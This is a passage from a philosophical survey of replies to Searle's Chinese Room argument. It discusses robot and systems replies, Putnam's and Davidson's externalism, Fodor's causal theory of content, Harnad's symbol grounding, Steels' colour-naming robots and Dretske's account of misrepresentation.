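Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher of the University of Sussex agreed with Searle that the room does not understand. In *How to Turn an Information Processor into an Understander* (1980), they argued that Searle had confused having the right form for a job with doing the job. An object shaped like a screwdriver may never drive a screw, and a process may likewise copy the steps a person goes through to understand a sentence without doing what those steps do for that person.

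They said a process must be able to interact with things like beliefs, motives, perceptions, inferences and decisions to count as understanding. The operator's handling of Chinese symbols does not interact with these, so a fire warning in Chinese will not send him running home. For the same reason, they denied that any existing AI program understood, believed, learned or perceived anything.

They conjectured that a motive is typically a stored description of a state of affairs, or a rule for choosing, that helps to control what the system attends to, which goals it sets and what it infers. In their view, the motives are the system's own only if they develop, along with its beliefs and skills, through feedback over a long series of experiences.

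They thought that the larger system needed the right computational properties, but not a body or any other particular physical properties. They saw no reason why a person who was totally paralysed, blind and deaf could not have thoughts, hopes and fears. But they argued that someone who had never interacted with the world in the normal way could not think about Paris, the Battle of Hastings or even his own body, because successful reference depends on causal relations. At best he would think about similar things in an imaginary world.

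Sloman and Croucher discuss all three things the room lacks in this commentary, but for different purposes. They include motives among the things that understanding has to connect with, and they use feedback to explain how a system could have motives of its own and contact with the world to explain how it could think about real things. Their position is quite different from the robot reply, because they would not credit a robot with understanding if it had a camera but no motives, though they might credit a mind that had no working senses.

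McCarthy's requirements are much harder to determine, because his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* never list the conditions that Dr. Jekyll would have to meet. They give a test only for belief, much like the one he applied to thermostats in 1979. His new example is telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared such simple cases to 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need numbers if sets never had more than one member. The test does not mention senses or limbs, so counting McCarthy as a supporter of the robot reply would be a mistake.

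Sloman and Croucher expected Searle to repeat his thought experiment with their larger system, and he did. He argued that the operator could follow any program they wrote without acquiring any of its beliefs or desires. They had objected in advance that this assumes, without argument, that no other mind could be based on Searle's mental processes without his knowing. Searle denied assuming this and wrote that, for all he knew, it might be false. He said he assumed only that you can't understand Chinese if you don't know what any Chinese words mean, and that this also applied to any subsystems inside him.

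Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but it leaves open whether a subsystem knows what the words mean. If the operator could have another mind inside him without knowing it, he could also be unaware of what that mind knows. His failure to find meaning in the symbols would then be poor evidence that they mean nothing to that mind.

### Dummies and minds

Some people at Berkeley and Stanford tried to strengthen the robot reply by combining it with others. In what Searle called the combination reply, the robot has a brain-shaped computer in its head that simulates a human brain synapse by synapse, and it behaves exactly like a person. Supporters of this reply argued that if we considered all this as a single system, we would surely have to credit it with intentionality.

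Searle agreed that it would be rational, and even irresistible, to suppose that the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Its behaviour alone would persuade us, and the copied synapses would make no difference. But if we found out that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols by rule, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". We could then explain its behaviour without supposing that it had a mind, so we would no longer have a reason to think it had one.

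Searle contrasted the robot with apes and dogs. He said we credit these animals with mental states partly because we cannot otherwise make sense of their behavior, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. John Marshall, another commentator, thought a chimpanzee's resemblance to us was weak grounds for such a large conclusion.

This argument is better than a mere appeal to the operator's ignorance, because it explains why learning about him should change our minds. But it may also count against people having beliefs, since a complete account of the chemistry of a person's brain might explain his behaviour without mentioning any. Schank made a similar point in his commentary, writing that all that goes on in a brain is chemical reactions and electrical impulses, "just so many Chinese symbols". Searle may be right to start from the facts that people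 have mental states and that brains cause them, but then the reason for treating the robot differently from us is what we already believe about brains, not that someone has explained how the robot works.

In 1986 the philosopher Georges Rey combined the systems reply with the robot reply. He argued that the isolated room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who senses and acts as well as talks. In 2002 he described what he called a modest mind, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, perceives, reasons, and makes decisions based on its goals and its representations of the world. It handles Chinese by translating it into and out of an internal code. Rey argued that to explain what it does, we would need to attribute to it the same states we attribute to a normal Chinese speaker.

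That directly answers the charge that the robot is a dummy. Suppose the robot walks to the kitchen. We could learn how each step came about from a list of every symbol the operator handled, but we might still need to know that the robot wanted a hamburger and believed there was one in the fridge. With only the list, we could not predict that it would go to the shop if the fridge was empty, unless we worked through the whole program. Searle would say that we describe the robot as wanting things only because it is convenient, as we do with the thermostat. Rey would need to show that this system's states are about hamburgers whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them that way.

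The computer scientist William Rapaport reviewed *Views into the Chinese Room*, the 2002 collection in which Rey's later essay appeared. He noted that Rey wants much more than a conversation manual, since the rules for Chinese must connect with the programs for other mental abilities. He suggested that this would take several rulebooks, probably with more than one person following them at the same time. No one person would then do all of the robot's processing, so it would be odd to choose one of them as the judge of what the robot understands.

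Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thought the operator was the wrong judge even if he worked alone. In 1988 she argued that people, not brains, see bean sprouts and understand English, and that brains make it possible for them to do so. On her view, looking for the robot's understanding in the man who replaces its brain is therefore a category mistake, an error about what kind of thing can have a property. Searle had already rejected this premise in his reply to Dennett. He thought that his brain did understand English, and that denying it was like saying "I digest pizza; my stomach and digestive tract don't." But even if brains do understand, the robot's brain consists of the operator together with the rulebook and the stores of symbols, so the operator's ignorance does not settle whether the robot understands.

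Boden also denied that programs are pure syntax. A program makes a machine do things, and she thought these built-in consequences give it a causal "toehold in semantics". A robot might then have causal powers that let it refer to a hamburger. The toehold seems very small without the robot's body. An instruction to compare two symbols may in some sense be about comparing them, but this does not make either symbol about hamburgers.

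In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Cole proposes asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer "My old friend Shakey", while the operator, asked the same question in English by telephone, might answer "These same four walls". Cole adds that if the robot smashed much of Tokyo while the operator was following his notebooks, the operator would not be guilty of murder. The different answers are good evidence that if anything in the robot sees Shakey, it is not the operator. They are much weaker evidence that anything sees Shakey, because Searle's dummy would give the same answers.

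### When the operator becomes the robot

Searle had answered the systems reply by having the operator memorise the rulebook, and he could try to answer the robot reply in a similar way, by having the operator absorb the robot. Dennett raised this possibility in 1980, asking whether Searle wouldn't understand Chinese if the robot were his own body.

Searle said it depended on the details. Suppose a rule tells him to pass the salt whenever someone holds up a certain sign. He would soon guess that the sign means "pass the salt" and so begin to learn Chinese. But if the case gave him no chance to attach any meaning to the symbols, he would learn nothing.

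Crane similarly thought it plausible that an operator who memorised the rules and began to act among Chinese people would before long realise what the symbols meant. Crane is probably right, but this does not help the robot reply much. The operator already knows what salt is, can see it on the table, and presumably wants to make sense of what he is doing. He learns Chinese as any traveller might, and we cannot infer from his success whether a program without his previous knowledge could do the same.

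Selmer Bringsjord and Ron Noel defended Searle in the 2002 collection with *Real Robots and the Missing Thought-Experiment in the Chinese Room Dialectic*. Rapaport reports that they drew on what they called "zombanimals", real robots that display outward behaviour like ours without consciousness. They then equipped the operator with the entire system. He appears to see things with understanding, but they said he "clearly" does not. Robots are more often used to argue against Searle, and a review in the Times Higher Education, *Output*, called Bringsjord and Noel's use of robot research surprising.

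Rapaport objected to the word "clearly", because the equipment someone would need to appear to see with understanding may be the same as the equipment needed to really do it. His objection seems right, though limited. If Bringsjord and Noel's robots are not conscious, they show that some outward behaviour does not require consciousness. But no robot of 2002 could talk freely about whatever was in front of it, so the robots could not show that such talk was possible without understanding. On that point, Bringsjord and Noel relied on the same intuition as Searle.

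Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, explains why the robot is a harder case for Searle than the room. In the original story, all input and output is on slips of paper, so the operator handles all of it. The robot takes in sights and sounds and produces movements, but the operator has access to none of these and handles only symbols that pass between the robot's parts. Supporters of the robot reply never said that a man in the control room would understand Chinese, so Schweizer calls it a non sequitur to reply that he doesn't. Dennett made the same complaint in *The New York Review of Books*, where he wrote that the new powers belong to the larger system and that nobody claims the man gains them.

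Schweizer grants for the sake of argument that Searle could become the whole robot and still, as a conscious subject, understand no Chinese. He argues that the name "Searle" would then refer both to the conscious subject, who does not understand, and to the whole body and brain, which carry out the program. If someone says in Chinese "Bring me the hamburger on the left", the body brings it, although the conscious subject could not have followed the instruction. Something can therefore be true of the body and brain without being true of the subject, and understanding Chinese may be another example.

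Schweizer's argument shows that the operator's failure to understand does not imply that the robot fails to understand, though it does not prove that the robot understands. Searle could restore the inference by adding that understanding must be conscious and that the operator's consciousness is the only one in the robot. He later linked understanding closely with consciousness. But the operator cannot rule out another consciousness in the robot, and Searle's reply to Sloman and Croucher had left open whether another mind might exist in him without his knowledge.

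Searle also cannot rely on his premise that syntax by itself is not enough for semantics. He began his answer to the robot reply by pointing out that it adds causal relations with the outside world to the handling of symbols. The premise covers only syntax alone, so it leaves open whether syntax together with those relations would be enough.

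## Meaning as a link to things, 1981 to 2011

A year after Searle's article, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument that symbols with no link to things are not about those things. In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam held that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and did not mean to draw anyone. So likeness is not enough to make one thing represent another. It is not necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" represents him and looks nothing like him. If the ant had traced those letters by accident, they would not have named him.

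Putnam thought the same was true of pictures and words in the mind. Suppose some spilled paint on a planet without trees happens to form a perfect likeness of a tree. People there who see it will have the same mental image that we have of a tree, but theirs is not an image of a tree. Or suppose a hypnotist makes Japanese sentences run through the head of a man who knows no Japanese, and makes him feel that he understands them. He still does not understand them. A feeling of understanding can be mistaken, though Searle relied on a different claim, that someone who finds no meaning in the symbols does not understand them.

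### The machine that talks about apples

Putnam next considered a machine that could pass Turing's test by conversing like a person, but had no eyes, ears or hands. It could chat about apples but not recognise one in front of it. Two such machines talking only to each other would continue even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that the machine's talk of apples no more refers to apples than the ant's track refers to Churchill.

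Putnam granted that the machine has some causal link to apples, because its designers had seen apples. He thought this link far too weak, since the machine would say the same things even if apples no longer existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because people still talk about dodos, which died out in the seventeenth century. But Putnam also pointed out that ordinary speakers have rules that take them from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to going to the shop. The machine has neither kind of rule for any word, whereas our talk of dodos belongs to a language that has such rules for birds, islands and bones.

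Searle's room is very like Putnam's machine. If every restaurant closed tomorrow, the room would give the same answers about hamburgers next week. But Putnam's own earlier work makes it harder to dismiss the room's link to things through its programmers. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he said that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because other people in his community can tell the two apart and he uses the word as they do. He called this the division of linguistic labour. If Putnam can borrow a reference from botanists, one may ask why the room cannot borrow one from its programmers.

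The natural answer, that Putnam intends to use the word as botanists do while the room intends nothing, takes for granted the kind of aboutness that the causal link was supposed to explain, because an intention is itself about something. A critic who wants to rely only on the room's isolation would do better to say, as with Napoleon, that we can borrow some words because we have direct contact with other things.

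Donald Davidson, a colleague of Searle's at Berkeley, made a related point in *Turing's Test* (1990). Someone who reads only a computer's printed answers can tell that they are good English sentences, but not whether the computer means anything by them. Davidson thought that to find out what a speaker means, we have to see what in our shared surroundings causes the speaker to say it. Suppose a computer in a café prints "The coffee is cold" when the coffee is cold, and something else when it is hot. An observer in the café would have a reason to connect the sentence with coffee, but someone with only the transcript would not, however long it was.

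Davidson held that the causes of what we say help to determine what we mean, and don't only give others evidence of it. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) he imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house and greets his friends. Davidson denied that it could mean anything by "house", because it never learned the word from houses. On this view, a robot switched on for the first time means nothing by its words, however good its cameras and other sensors are. Many people find this hard to believe of the copy, since it would answer any question about houses as well as Davidson could.

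Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, denies that a lack of causal links implies a lack of thought. He accepts that some concepts include a link between a thinker and an object, but calls Davidson's reasoning "entirely fallacious". Numbers are the obvious difficulty for Davidson, because people can think about them but can't physically interact with them. Davidson could reply that people learn to count by counting things, which is true, but this doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring the concept of a number.

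### Are thoughts in the head?

Putnam and Davidson were both externalists, and Putnam's most famous argument for externalism also comes from the 1975 paper. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" is XYZ rather than H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows what the liquid is made of. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could be alike in everything in their heads, apart from the water in their brains. But the first man's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ, so what is in the head does not determine what the word refers to.

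Searle argued against this in *Intentionality* (1983). He thought that what is in the head fixes the conditions under which a belief would be true, and that the world only determines whether they are met. In the Twin Earth case, he argued, each man uses "water" to mean whatever is the same kind of stuff as the liquid causing *these* experiences. The two men's thoughts have the same kind of content, but each man's thought refers to his own experiences and so picks out a different liquid. In the same way, two people can both think "my mother" and be thinking of different women.

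Searle's answer to Twin Earth is a good one, and it narrows the disagreement. He accepts that which liquid a man is talking about depends on which liquid is causing his experiences. He denies that this causal link is enough on its own, because it needs a mind that already represents "the stuff causing this". A camera would therefore help the room on Putnam's account, but on Searle's it would help only if the room already had experiences for its symbols to refer to.

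Both philosophers used the case of a brain kept alive in a vat. In Putnam's version, the brain has been there all its life, and a computer feeds its nerve endings the signals that a body would have sent. When the brain tries to raise a hand, the computer makes it seem to see and feel the hand going up. Putnam also supposed that all sentient creatures have always been brains in vats, by cosmic accident, so no outside programmer has ever seen a tree. He argued that when such a brain thinks "there is a tree", it is not thinking about trees. If its words refer to anything, they refer to something like its images, or the computer states that produce them. So its thought "I am a brain in a vat" cannot be true.

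Searle drew the opposite lesson. He held that each of us already is a brain in a vat, because the skull is a vat and everything we learn about the world arrives as impacts on the nervous system. He concluded that a brain in a vat could have any belief that we can have.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says it is far from clear what Putnam's argument proves. *Brains in a Vat* criticizes his causal theory of reference, arguing that the theory and his other assumptions together imply that we cannot know what we mean or think. If my word "tree" might refer to trees or to states of a computer, and I can't tell which from inside, then I don't seem to know what I am saying. An externalist can answer that in either case I mean trees by "tree", and that I know this much without checking.

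The brain in a vat is often offered as a counterexample to the isolation objection, because it is isolated but has a mind. It clearly refutes the version on which understanding requires current contact with the world. A woman whose brain was put into a vat last night can still wonder this morning whether there are any apples left in her kitchen. But she had plenty of contact before. A brain that has been in a vat all its life is a harder case. Putnam denies that it thinks about trees, though not that it is conscious or that it thinks. If he is right, isolation explains why the room's word for hamburger is not about hamburgers, but not why nobody in the room understands anything by it, which is what Searle wanted to explain.

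The lifelong brain is also less isolated than the room. The computer sends it signals all day, its own efforts change the signals it gets next, and it is surprised when they are not what it expected. It therefore has contact and feedback, though with a computer instead of trees. A better test would be a brain that had never received any signals, like the lifelong isolate who, according to Sloman and Croucher, could at best think about an imaginary world. It is hard to be confident that such a brain would think at all, and if it didn't, the reason might be that brains fail to develop without stimulation.

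### The cow on a dark night

In 1980 Fodor said that the right causal links would give a robot's symbols meaning. Searle objected that Fodor could not say which links those were, and Fodor spent much of the next decade trying to specify them.

He began with what he called the crude causal theory, on which a symbol in the head means *horse* if horses, and only horses, reliably cause it to occur. The theory is attractive because the link does not depend on anyone noticing or interpreting it, so it could explain how aboutness arises in a world that starts without any. It also has a definite implication for Searle's room. If the Chinese symbol for hamburger means anything to the room, it means slips of paper with certain shapes on them, because those are what reliably cause the operator to copy it out.

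But other things cause the symbol too. Suppose that a farmer thinks *horse* a hundred times in a year. A horse caused the thought 97 times, and a cow seen on a dark night caused it the other three. The symbol is then reliably caused by something that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night, so by the crude theory that is what it means. But then the farmer was right all hundred times and could never have been wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake becomes a correct use of a symbol that means "this or that".

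A signal is not always about its most frequent cause. A nervous deer may bolt at every rustle, and the wind causes nearly all of the rustles, but we would not conclude that the deer's alarm is about the wind.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later in *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor tried to solve this problem by asking which link depends on which. Cows on dark nights cause the farmer to think *horse* only because horses cause that thought and a cow in the dark looks like a horse. If horses stopped causing the thought, cows in the dark would too. But a farmer who bought a better torch would stop mistaking cows for horses and still recognise horses. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his account, the symbol means *horse* because the link with cows depends on the link with horses, but not the other way round.

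This account is ingenious, and unlike Fodor's position in 1980, it can be tested against examples. The look of a horse is an awkward one. Horses cause the farmer's thought through the patterns they cast on his retinas. If those patterns no longer caused the thought, horses would not cause it either. But if horses stopped producing the patterns, the patterns would still cause the thought. The link with horses therefore seems to depend on the link with the patterns, so on this account the symbol ought to mean a pattern on the retina. Fodor answered that no particular pattern is needed, because the farmer can also recognize a horse by a whinny or a hoofprint, and the list of such signs has no end.

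Fodor's answer works better for farmers than for simple robots. A robot's camera might trigger symbol 17 whenever it sees a hamburger or a plastic model of one. An engineer could add a smell sensor so that only real hamburgers trigger the symbol, or just as easily wire the sensor so that only plastic ones do. Either link can exist without the other, and nothing about the robot makes one change a correction and the other a fault. With the farmer, we are sure which change would be a correction because he is trying to find his horse. Fodor did not want his theory to rely on what the farmer is trying to do, because trying is already about something. Other philosophers tried to distinguish corrections from faults by what a creature had learned or what natural selection had favoured.

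### From a dictionary to a zebra

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) turned these worries into a problem for engineers in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which asked how the meanings of symbols could be intrinsic to the system that uses them, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word leads to other unknown words, and the search never reaches what any of them means. Learning Chinese this way would be difficult as a second language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it, but they already have a language and know what kings, grain and taxes are. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature in addition to the dictionary.

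He did not think it was enough to say, as Fodor had, that the symbols must be connected to the world in the right way, because finding the right way seemed to him almost the same problem as explaining the mind. He criticised the idea of an independent symbol-handling module that needs only to be plugged into a camera, because the hard part is picking out the things a symbol refers to from the camera's signals.

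Harnad's own proposal starts with people's abilities to discriminate, which means judging whether two things are alike and how alike they are, and to identify, which means giving the same name, such as "horse", to everything in a category. He thought discrimination needs *iconic representations*, inner copies of the shapes that things cast on the senses. To compare two horses, you lay one copy over the other and see how far they differ. These copies are not enough for identification, because there are endlessly many of them and the shapes cast by horses blend into those cast by mules and donkeys. Identification needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that separate members of a category from the things you might confuse with them.

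To see how this produces the meaning of a new word, take a girl who has never seen a zebra. She meets many horses, donkeys and cows, and each time someone tells her whether she has named the animal correctly. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this part of the learning, by adjusting the weight it gives to each feature until the names come out right. She learns "stripes" the same way, from shirts and awnings. Then someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes:

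"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

At the zoo she sees a brown mare, which has the features she has learned to look for in a horse but no stripes, and a tiger, which has stripes but isn't a horse. The animal in the next enclosure has both the horse's features and stripes, so she correctly calls it a zebra the first time she sees one. Her word "zebra" was defined only by other words, but it inherited its grounding from them. The Chinese dictionary has much the same entry, "striped horse", but it was useless to the learner who had only the dictionary.

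Someone who knows only that a zebra is a horse with stripes would mistake a horse in a striped blanket for a zebra. Harnad allowed for such mistakes, because later experience can change the features that ground a word. He claimed only that some words must be connected directly to the senses, not that "horse" and "stripes" are among them. His scheme relies on feedback as well as contact with the world, since its neural network can find the right features only if it receives a signal when a name is wrong.

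Harnad thought meaning comes only when grounded names enter a system of symbols with rules for combining them. In his view, an inner copy of a horse does not mean a horse, just as the image in a camera does not. A reliable habit of saying "horse" at horses is not yet a meaningful statement, because the name cannot combine with others to say anything. A system with meaning would have to pass a formal test of whether it is a symbol system and a behavioural test of whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to.

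A machine passes what Harnad called the Total Turing Test when it can do all this, and hold a conversation, as well as a person can. Turing's own test involves only symbols going in and out, while the total test requires a robot that can also deal with the things the symbols are about.

Harnad accepted Searle's argument against the computer in the room, but in *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989) he explained why he thought it failed against such a robot. The argument works because a program is the same whatever carries it out, so Searle can carry it out himself and report that he does not understand. But turning light into signals is a physical process, not a step in a program, and Searle can't do it by following rules on paper. If he works only with the symbols that come from the camera, he is not doing everything the robot does, an objection Schweizer later made too. If he does the camera's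 job himself by looking at the hamburger, he really sees it.

This is a neat dilemma, but it is less clear that the camera makes the difference between understanding and not understanding. Harnad noted that if a symbolic simulation of a neural network can do everything the network can, then the network is just a special kind of program. The operator could then carry out nearly everything between the camera and the motors by hand, including picking out horses. He could not replace the camera and motors themselves, but it would be surprising if they supplied the understanding, since blind and paralysed people still understand. Harnad could reply that in people the sensory part runs through much of the brain and cannot be detached. That may be how human brains are built, but someone could build the robot differently.

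Harnad admitted that even a robot that passed both his tests might lack "subjective meaning", though he thought passing them was as close as we could hope to get. Later critics asked whether his scheme solved even the problem he had set. One such critique, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), returns to the question for language models.

### Robots that make up their own words

Luc Steels, a Belgian researcher in artificial intelligence, declared the problem solved in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). He agreed with Harnad that a robot must establish for itself how its symbols relate to the world. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Steels didn't count this as a solution, because Shakey's programmers had decided what "big" and "pyramid" meant and written it into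 the program. He also excluded robots that learn words from examples, writing that their meanings, like Shakey's, still come from us, since people choose the examples and supply the language.

His own robots played a guessing game about colours. The most advanced were humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, with cameras, microphones and touch sensors. Two robots walk up to a table with several coloured samples on it. One becomes the speaker and picks a sample without revealing which. It looks for a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others. If it has no such category, it makes one around the colour it sees. It then says its word for the category, or makes up a word from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer guesses which sample the speaker means and points to it. After a success, both robots raise the score that ties the word to the category and lower the scores of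 rival words. After a failure, they lower the score of the word they used, and the hearer can use the feedback to guess what the word meant.

The robots began with no colour categories and no words. Steels reported results for 20 agents, which took turns using the robots because there were more agents than bodies. At first the agents could succeed only by chance. As the games went on, successful words spread, the agents' colour categories became more alike, and they succeeded almost every time. Agents that sorted colours without talking about them also learned to tell the samples apart, but their categories varied much more. Talking therefore influenced which categories the agents formed.

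In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), Steels and Belpaeme had described the work behind this game more modestly. They wanted to know how best to design robots that can communicate about places nobody has foreseen, such as a distant planet, and they left open what their models implied about people. In a commentary, *Language and the game of life*, Harnad wrote that their simulations had all the right components but that "they are put together wrongly". He objected that colours are not typical categories and that language is more than naming. He thought language evolved because it lets us acquire categories by instruction, as the girl acquired "zebra", and a game in which everyone looks at the same samples leaves this out.

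The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi had set a stricter standard in 2005, which they called the zero semantical commitment condition. Under it, a robot must work out the meanings of its symbols itself, with none built in and none supplied from outside by anyone who already has them. It may have sensors, motors and ways of learning, as long as these do not bring meanings with them. Their paper, *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight proposals and found that all of them broke the condition.

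They objected to the neural network in Harnad's proposal. If a trainer chooses the examples and corrects the answers, the trainer supplies the meanings. If the network finds patterns without a trainer, someone must still have given it biases towards some patterns and must check that what it finds makes sense. They also argued that an earlier version of the guessing game, which Paul Vogt had offered as a solution, assumes each robot already has meaningful symbols and shows only how two robots come to share them. They remarked that adding more learners who have only the Chinese dictionary does not help.

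Comparing the colour game to a dictionary seems unfair, because the robots have the colours in front of them and the outcome of each round changes their categories. Still, the game does not meet the condition, because its designers decided that the robots should play, what counts as winning, and what happens to the scores afterwards.

But then it isn't obvious that anything could meet the condition. Children are born with biases in what they see and hear, and their parents correct them in a language the parents already speak, yet we don't conclude that the children's words are meaningless. Whether a system has meanings is a separate question from how it got them, so a robot that got help may have meanings even if its case doesn't explain how meaning originates.

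Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that the condition can't be met, even by the solution Taddeo and Floridi later proposed. They described a simple machine that follows a wall, and treated the internal states that go with its actions as the first meanings of its symbols. They insisted that it has no built-in goal. Müller replies that without goals the machine can't try to do anything, nothing is better than anything else, and no use of a symbol can be right or wrong. The machine would then be like a sunflower turning to the sun, and Taddeo and Floridi didn't attribute meaning to sunflowers. If the machine does have a goal, that goal came from somewhere, and the machine breaks their condition.

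Müller presses Steels on the same point. The robots "succeed" when the hearer points to the right sample, but Müller asks for whom this is a success, since it was the programmers who wanted them to agree. He grants that the robots reproduce part of what communication does, but adds Searle's example that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. Steels thought it was a mistake to demand a special biological ingredient. For him, what matters is how the parts of a system work together, just as money stays money when the coins change. Müller's question about success is harder for Steels to dismiss, because Steels had written that something is meaningful only if it is important in some way, for instance for survival. If telling blue from green makes no difference to a robot beyond its score in the game, the robot has contact and feedback but may still lack the importance that Steels said meaning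 requires.

### Was Helen Keller in a Chinese room?

All these proposals explain meaning by a relation between symbols and things outside them. The computer scientist William Rapaport thought that relations among symbols could be enough. In *How Helen Keller Used Syntactic Semantics to Escape from a Chinese Room* (2006), he argued that Keller had grown up "in a sort of Chinese Room" and that a computer could come to understand language the way she did.

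In Rapaport's theory, the mind works with internal states that stand in for things. When you touch water, your nerves produce one such state, and when someone spells "water" into your hand, they produce another. Both are inside the same system, so the relation between a word and a thing becomes a relation between two internal symbols, which is a matter of syntax. He called this "syntactic semantics". Helen Keller's teacher had been spelling words into her hand for weeks, but Keller kept confusing "mug" with "water". At the water pump, she realised that the word was the name of what she was feeling, and soon that everything has a name. Rapaport used a computer system for representing knowledge to analyse what she had added to the symbols she already had.

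In *Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room*, the philosopher Jason Ford answered that Rapaport and Searle use the words "syntax" and "semantics" differently, so Rapaport had not addressed Searle's argument. For Searle, the symbols in the room have no interpretation for the person handling them, whereas Keller's sense of cold water on her skin did mean something to her. Rapaport (2010) replied in *Yes, She Was!* that Ford had misunderstood his theory.

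Ford seems right about the difference between Keller and the operator. With a Chinese-to-Korean dictionary, the operator could match every Chinese word to a Korean one, but he knows no Korean either, so he still wouldn't know what the Chinese words meant. Matching helped Keller because she already knew what water was like to touch and to drink. She could also see and hear until she was nineteen months old, and she later remembered having kept a sound for water, "wah-wah", after her illness. Rapaport can say that this knowledge consisted of further connections among internal symbols, built up through her senses. He would then have to explain why those connections amounted to knowing what water is, when the operator could copy every one of them on paper without learning it.

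## Learning from consequences and being able to be wrong, 1984 to 2014

When Helen Keller confused "mug" with "water", her teacher could see the mistake and try again. Nobody can correct Searle's original room this way, because complaining about an answer doesn't change the rulebook.

The computer scientist Peter Kugel thought this made the room a poor imitation of a computer. In *The Chinese Room Is a Trick* (2004), he agreed that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But he thought this was because the room lacks the memory a computer has, and that adding that memory would produce understanding.

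Suppose a visitor writes "My name is Li" and, two slips later, "What is my name?" If each reply depends only on the slip in the operator's hand, everyone who asks will get the same name. The room calculates

reply = *f*(slip)

whereas a room with a notebook calculates

(reply, new notes) = *g*(slip, old notes)

Searle could easily add a notebook to the room, and his account of the systems reply already mentions scratch paper. He could also add rules for revising the rules. Say the rulebook lists two answers to a question about hamburgers, with scores of 5 and 4, and tells him to give the one with the higher score. Whenever a certain shape comes back, he takes a point off the answer he has just given. The shape means "wrong", but he doesn't know that. After two complaints the first answer is down to 3, so he switches to the second, which improves the room's Chinese without teaching him any.

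Kugel seems right about the original room, but the repair gives Searle no reason to change his mind. Understanding also probably doesn't require a memory that keeps changing. After brain surgery in 1953, an American patient named Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories. He forgot conversations within minutes but still understood English, which he had learned before the operation. So if feedback matters to understanding, it may matter because of what it did in the past.

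### A job that a state can fail at

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, tried to explain what past feedback does. In 1985 he agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, and that we add by using them. Dretske's *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) argued that symbols carry information in the true sense only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he described how an inner state could acquire such relevance. Stich's *Building Belief* (1990) sets out the account using the example of a rat in a box. The rat gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on.

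Dretske's account begins with indication. Smoke indicates fire if there would be no smoke without fire. In his strict sense, one thing indicates another only if the probability of the second, given the first, is 1 under the local conditions. A doorbell, in his example, indicates that someone is at the door, but it would no longer do so if squirrels began to press the button. A bell that rings when nobody is there does not indicate a visitor, so indication can't be false.

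The rat has an inner state that occurs only when the light is on. At first this state has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar. After enough rewards, the state makes the rat press it. According to Dretske, learning gave the state this role because the state indicates that the light is on.

The state now has the function of indicating the light, and anything with a function can fail to perform it. Dretske says that such a state represents the light, and he treats it as at least a primitive belief. A thermostat also contains an indicator with a function, a metal strip that bends with the temperature. A designer gave the strip its function, whereas the rat's state acquired its function from what happened to the rat.

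Dretske cared about failure because he thought it was essential to meaning. In a passage Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, Dretske wrote that a system's power to get things right is "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get them wrong.

In an invented example, a hen has a brain state, C, that occurs whenever she hears a bucket clank. In her first month the bucket clanks 40 times, and it always contains grain. At first she runs to the fence at only one clank in ten. Each time she runs and gets grain, her chance of running at the next clank rises by a fifth of the difference between its current value and 1. It therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.28 after one reward, 0.42 after two and 0.90 after ten.

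In the second month the farmer's son starts carrying gravel in the same bucket. The bucket clanks 50 times that month, 45 times with grain in it and 5 times with gravel. On the crude causal theory, C means "grain or gravel" and is right all 50 times. On Dretske's account, C got its function in the first month, when it indicated grain, so it is wrong the five times the bucket holds gravel, whether or not anyone is watching the hen.

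But the example works only because grain followed every clank in the first month. If three of the first 40 buckets had held gravel, the probability of grain given a clank would have been 37/40, or about 0.93. C would not then have indicated grain in the strict sense, so learning could not have recruited it for indicating grain, even though the hen would have learned to run almost as quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor doubted that the world meets this requirement often enough. Dretske seems to need a looser notion of indication, though he had argued against one.

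Stich raised the more troubling question of what the state has the job of indicating. The hen's internal state, C, indicated grain, but it also indicated a clank and that running to the fence would bring a meal. If its job was to indicate a clank, the hen was right all 50 times, because the bucket did clank. The rat's state likewise indicates that the light is on, that a switch has connected the bar to the food, and that pressing will now pay off with food. Stich wrote that he had no idea how to choose between some of these.

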